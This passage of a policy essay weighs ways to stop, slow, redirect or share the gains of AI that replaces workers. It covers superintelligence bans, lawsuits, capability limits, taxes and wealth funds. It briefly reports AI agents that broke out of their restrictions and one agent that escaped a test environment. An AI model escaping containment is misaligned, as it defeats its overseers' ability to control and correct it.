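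Nuclear weapons don't fit the argument very well either. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them now, although many more could build them, and the world's stockpile has fallen from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Treaties, inspections and pressure from allies clearly had some effect. But nine is still discouraging for opponents of an Obsoleting Machine, because a single owner could rent it to employers everywhere.

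The founders also concede that delay may be possible. A twenty-year delay would make little difference to the course of civilisation, but it would cover the rest of a fifty-year-old bookkeeper's career. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help speed up automation, and if one small company can bring full automation forward, other people can presumably delay it.

Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, objects that the founders ignore the chance that humanity will get better at acting together. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit argues that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose its technologies. This may be true over a century, but it is little help to anyone hoping to stop a technology by 2030. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes a position in between, arguing that automation will come but that societies can still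 end up in very different places.

The Cosmos Institute's more practical reply is to build "the AI equivalent of renewable energy", meaning powerful AI that keeps people involved. Solar panels became a cheap substitute for coal partly because governments subsidised them for decades while they were expensive. The founders accept that people can restrict a technology when something else does the job nearly as well. Full automation may therefore be avoidable if engineering and tax policy can make AI that assists workers nearly as profitable as AI that replaces them.

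### The Nuclear Freeze

Lovely answers people who think they can't stop the Project by pointing to the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s. According to the historian Henry Richard Maar, the campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop building, testing and deploying nuclear weapons. His *Freeze!* (2022) describes a grassroots movement that spread across the United States during a dangerous period of the Cold War. The Progressive's *Where is the Protest* (2024) reports that 177 towns in Vermont voted for a freeze, and that a million people marched to Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982.

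Supporters credit the rally with helping to persuade Ronald Reagan to meet and negotiate with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The two countries signed a major arms treaty in 1987. But Gorbachev only came to power in 1985, and he had his own economic reasons to want fewer missiles, so it is hard to say how much the marchers achieved. The historian Vincent Intondi found that people who attended had mixed feelings about the rally, according to a summary of his talk by NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. The United Nations session the marchers were trying to influence produced no agreed document, and the arms race did not seem to slow.

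The superpowers never adopted the nuclear freeze. They eventually reached a different agreement, which was better in one respect because it led them to destroy a whole class of missiles. The campaign is therefore decent evidence that a mass movement can change what leaders think they have to do, but weak evidence that it can get what it asks for.

The Freeze also had an easier target, because scrapping nuclear warheads took away no tool or service that voters used. Stopping AI development would mean asking many voters to give up improvements to a product they use every day. Campaigning against particular uses might be easier, but it would be a much smaller aim than Lovely's.

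### Rivalry with China

The nuclear Freeze campaigners asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to halt because few Americans would have supported stopping alone. Proposals to halt AI development face the same problem, as the Trump administration has so far declined to regulate the industry heavily for fear of harming the country's ability to compete with China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

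How hard this is to overcome depends on what each government wants most. If both would rather see everyone stop than be the only one to carry on, neither gains by cheating, and a joint halt can last as long as each has enough evidence that the other has stopped. If either would prefer to carry on alone, it will cheat unless somebody can catch and punish it. Inspectors would probably start by counting chips, since large data centres are hard to hide.

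Several industry leaders have said they would stop if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes some of them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too, and Dario Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. These promises require nothing of the executives while nobody else has stopped, but they are useful to anyone drafting a treaty, because the executives would find it awkward to oppose one that met their conditions.

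Competition with China is a stronger argument against limiting dangerous AI than against protecting workers, because a hospital in Ohio that keeps its nurses will not lose patients to one in Shanghai. A government could protect most jobs in hospitals, schools and courts whatever China did, though the services would be more expensive. Jobs in software and bookkeeping would be harder to protect, because foreign firms can sell those services remotely and would undercut firms in any country that insisted on using people.

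### Banning superintelligence

Proposals to stop or slow AI development mostly concern safety, although some would block an Obsoleting Machine as a side effect. The proposals that aim to reduce replacement itself come from economists who want to redirect AI. Plans for public funds and basic income would allow replacement but change who gets the money.

Lovely wants to stop the effort, as his subtitle says, while his publisher promises "a plan for deciding its future democratically". These aims could conflict, because Friis and Riley's survey suggests that a democratic decision could go against him. A reformer who thinks the choice belongs to the public would have to accept that result, and one who thinks the machine is wrong however people vote needs a different argument, probably closer to Conti's.

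The most ambitious American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the plan, lists the penalties for breaking the ban as the "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

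Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposed ban defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It contains no test based on jobs or wages. The reasons they gave were about control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes AI agents that broke out of their restrictions at OpenAI and the danger of new bioweapons. Sanders has complained about AI and jobs for years, so he presumably left unemployment out on purpose.

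The words "match or" in the definition matter to workers because AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks is roughly what DeepMind means by AGI, and a ban on it would cover nearly any machine able to do every office job. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports the bill's definition as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Under that wording, a developer could argue that a machine exactly as good as an average accountant was legal. Courts would have trouble applying either version, since models are already far better than people at some tasks and very bad at others.

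Companies might also get round the ban by using several narrow systems, such as one for bookkeeping and another for customer service. Neither would match people across a broad range of tasks, but together they could replace much of an office's staff.

The bill does contain a test of replacement for one occupation, AI research, but it gives no comparable protection to others, such as bookkeeping. Del Schlangen, who opposes the bill, explains in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that it also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. OpenAI's first goal is an automated AI researcher, so the bill would outlaw what the company says it is trying to build.

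Schlangen objects that this would make today's models illegal. In September the sponsors themselves said current models could automate research to build smarter AI. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Schlangen also complains that the bill would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and that it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (AI that designs and builds better AI) once without defining it. These are fair criticisms of the drafting, though supporters who want development to stop might be content for the ban to cover current models.

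Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. Such a ban could slow the arrival of an Obsoleting Machine if developers need recursive self-improvement to build one. It would do much less if they can build one by hiring more lawyers and accountants to write training exercises.

A successful ban would also have drawbacks. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), argues that it would sacrifice medical research, higher productivity and lower prices. Korinek and Suh's simulation gives his point some support, because holding back automation in it reduces output. Sanders and Casar would reply that they want to give up superintelligence and keep useful AI. Whether that is possible depends on whether finding new cures requires AI that can do everything.

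In September, Cappelletti said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won back control in the November elections (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), which improves the chances of some AI law. President Trump still prefers to let the companies regulate themselves, though he has shown some openness to guardrails.

### The lawsuit against the developers

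A court could in theory stop development without Congress. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law that lets a court order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. It quotes warnings by the companies' executives, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly".

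The complaint opens with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. This is a sensible legal choice. American law generally does not forbid companies to replace workers with machines, so an argument about jobs would give a court little to enforce. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the public's health or enjoyment, which judges have some experience of ordering people to stop.

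The suit could still affect the replacement of human labour if it succeeded. According to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs list five practices as unlawful, including developing AGI. Since OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, an order against building it would come close to forbidding an Obsoleting Machine.

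Success in that form looks unlikely. A single state judge would have to halt an industry with trillions of dollars in commitments, largely because of harms that have not happened yet. The order would also not bind developers who were not defendants, including those in China. A narrower order is more plausible. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to bar OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Such orders would in effect end once a company had satisfied the court about safety, and the company could then resume automating work such as bookkeeping.

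### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

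OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. Altman and Brockman wrote that this had "a real competitive cost". The pause is some evidence against Mechanize's view, since a leading developer did stop for a while. The competitive disadvantage also helps explain why OpenAI wants rivals to accept the same limits.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of n words and gives the correct next word a probability of p₁, then p₂, and so on. Then

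perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives four correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. The model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the pretraining loss.

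Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on 4 December and welcomed the attempt at a shared measure. But loss describes a model before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

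Kaplan worries that AI might improve itself without human oversight. His objection matters even more for workers, because reinforcement learning is the stage at which developers train models in copies of Excel and Slack. A developer that had reached the limit on perplexity could put all its spare computing power into training on office jobs.

Even with a perfect measure, the proposal would allow full automation. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI goes beyond people, while an Obsoleting Machine only has to match human ability. A bookkeeper whose employer has bought software just as good at the job gains nothing from a rule that stops the software becoming ten times better. The proposal concerns safety, and it could slow replacement only if the monitoring it requires proved hard and developers had to wait for it.

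Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking it. In a suit filed in September, the plaintiffs claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google illegally coordinated to slow AI development, which may have harmed paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Within two months, Public Citizen and the other non-profits had sued the same four companies for not stopping. Legislation would remove the antitrust obstacle, since companies would be obeying the same law rather than making an agreement with each other.

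### Fewer data centres

In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would halt construction until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. The findings at the start of the bill quote Musk and Amodei on AI replacing workers, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

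The bill would affect wages more directly than the ban on superintelligence. If developers could not build more data centres, chip-hours would cost more than they otherwise would, which would raise the limit that the cost of machines puts on wages. The bill also would not need an agreed definition of superintelligence, and inspectors could check compliance by counting buildings.

The moratorium has two obvious weaknesses. Better software reduces the chip-hours each task needs, so a chip shortage protects bookkeepers only until developers learn to automate bookkeeping with fewer chips. Companies could also build abroad and sell the results to American employers over the internet. While the moratorium lasted, a hospital that wanted AI to read scans would also pay more for it.

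### The Turing Trap

Other proposals would let AI improve but change what it is for. Erik Brynjolfsson, who later led the payroll study of young workers, set out the main argument in *The Turing Trap*, a 2022 essay in *Daedalus*. He argues that researchers, managers and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people, a goal Alan Turing's test encouraged, and too little into machines that help people do new things.

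He argues that workers lose bargaining power when a machine can do their jobs, because the employer no longer needs them, and they come to depend on whoever controls the technology. A machine that is useful only alongside a worker might add the same amount to output, but the employer still needs that worker, who can insist on a share of the gains. The trap is that as more people lose their bargaining power, they also lose the political influence they would need to change course.

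Brynjolfsson adds that imitation limits how much richer society can get. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, built machines that did all the work of ancient Greece, such as herding sheep and making pots. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the gains since then came from things nobody could do before.

Mechanize's founders would answer that their machine could also invent antibiotics. This is a good reply to the story about Daedalus, but it does not address the argument about bargaining power, and that argument gets stronger as the machine improves.

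A harder problem is that a tool can help one worker while weakening another. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents given an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average, and novices 34 per cent more, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. The tool had learned from the best agents' conversations, so although it augmented everyone in the textbook sense, it also made experienced agents easier to replace with new ones. By Brynjolfsson's own reasoning, those agents probably lost bargaining power.

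A regulator cannot easily tell whether a company is building AI to replace workers or to assist them, since the same model can do both. Efforts to redirect AI development therefore have to focus mainly on buyers and research budgets.

### Taxes and research for AI that helps workers

In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson propose policies to steer AI towards helping workers. They want governments to tax the employment of workers and the ownership of machines and algorithms at the same rate, and to fund research into AI that complements people, because private companies do too little of it. They also want rules against intrusive monitoring of workers, and a group of AI experts inside government who could advise on what public schools and health programmes should buy.

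American taxes favour machines over workers. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, estimated that labour faced an effective tax rate of between 25 and 33 per cent, while equipment and software faced about 5 per cent after the tax cuts of 2017. In a simplified example, if a worker will do a job for $40,000 a year after tax and a machine costs $45,000 a year before tax, the worker is cheaper without taxes. If the employer must add 25 per cent for the worker and 5 per cent for the machine, the worker costs $50,000 and the machine $47,250, so the employer saves money by automating the job.

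| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| Cost with 25% tax on labour and 5% on machines | $50,000 | $47,250 |
| Cost with 15% tax on both | $46,000 | $51,750 |

The employer buys the machine under the unequal rates, even though it uses more resources than the worker would. If the rates were equal, the worker would keep the job and society would be no poorer.

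Equal taxes would prevent some pointless automation now, but only where AI saves the employer little, and they would do almost nothing against a cheap Obsoleting Machine. If AI could do the same job for $4,000 a year, it would cost $5,000 even with a 25 per cent tax, and the employer would still save $45,000 by switching. A government could tax AI far more heavily than people, but it would be deliberately holding back the technology and would face the same problem of foreign competition as a ban.

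Brynjolfsson also argues that replacing workers with AI would leave a government that depends on taxing pay short of money just when it needed to support people who had lost their wages. For example, two companies might each use AI to earn $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both would owe corporation tax, but only the first would pay payroll taxes, and only its workers would pay income tax.

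Public purchasing may be a promising way to redirect AI development. Governments pay for a large part of health care and most schooling, and they could favour tools that let nurses do more of doctors' work or help teachers see which pupils are stuck. That would give developers a market for AI that depends on nurses and teachers. Kulveit and colleagues' tests of people and AI working together would help buyers choose. But a hospital under pressure to cut spending would still save money by buying the kind of system Doctorow describes, with one radiologist where there had been ten, unless its funders refused to pay for it.

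All of these measures depend on machines leaving something for people to do. Redirecting AI could have a considerable effect during the years when machines can do most tasks but not all. Once a machine could do a whole job alone, there would be no human work left for AI to assist, and only customers' preferences or the law would keep a person in that job.

### Sharing the proceeds

The remaining plans accept that machines may replace workers and try to ensure that the workers are still paid. Developers find these plans the easiest to support because they can keep building the same product.

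Besides his bans, Sanders has a plan of this kind, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would take half the stock of the largest AI companies in a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. He estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Critics quoted there call the idea "nutty" and warn that companies would move abroad.

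Developers' own proposals are smaller or more distant. Amodei described a "token tax" to Axios in 2025, under which the government might take perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue each time somebody used a model. In his 2021 essay, Altman suggested an annual tax of 2.5 per cent on the value of large companies, payable in shares, and on the value of private land. He expected it to pay each American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund in its April 2026 policy paper.

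The table compares these on the same basis. The first row shows the result if the industry earns the $0.9 trillion a year it might need to repay its investors, and all the tax goes to America's 270 million adults.

| Plan | Yearly payment per person | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's token tax at 3% | About $100 | AI revenue of $0.9 trillion |
| Sanders's fund | Over $1,000 | Shares worth $7 trillion |
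| Altman's 2021 fund | About $13,500 | Company and land values roughly doubling |
| Mechanize's future payments | Over $150,000 | Output and tax revenue growing tenfold |

A typical full-time American worker earns about $60,000 a year. Only the payment that depends on a tenfold larger economy would replace that wage. Sanders's fund would pay out about $340 billion a year, less than 3 per cent of what American workers now earn.

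Ownership has an advantage over a fixed payment, because the fund would grow if AI companies took over more of the economy. But its growth would depend on which companies it owned. In Restrepo's model the income goes to the owners of computing power, so shares in a developer that rents its chips might be worth surprisingly little. Sanders's plan seems to include companies that own computing power. If half the shares are worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion, eight times Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, so the total must include some of the technology giants that own the data centres.

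A public stake would also give every voter a reason to want the Project to succeed. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and few Alaskan politicians now campaign against the dividend or the oil. Lovely wants the public to be able to stop the industry, and a cheque that rises with AI companies' profits would make that harder. But if the shares carried voting rights, a government that owned half of a company would have a vote on what it built, which is more than any of the other plans offer.

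Basic income has better evidence behind it than wealth funds do, though not about this situation. A non-profit that Altman helped to fund gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month, and found that those with the larger payment worked a little over an hour less per week. Critics of basic income took this as a sign that it discourages work, which would hardly matter if machines did all the work. Everyone in the trial could still look for a job, so it can't show how people would live on such a payment if there were no jobs.

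None of this would restore a surgeon's sense of purpose or workers' power to strike. It would help most if a government set it up while employers still needed workers, because a party that broke its promise would then face strikes as well as angry voters.

The payments in Amodei's, Altman's and Sanders's plans would also go to people in only one country, although AI could replace workers anywhere. If an American company's AI replaced the staff of a call centre in Manila, Sanders's plan would pay the dividends to Americans. The Philippine government could tax the companies that bought the service, but it would own none of the chips and could not tax the developer's profits in California.
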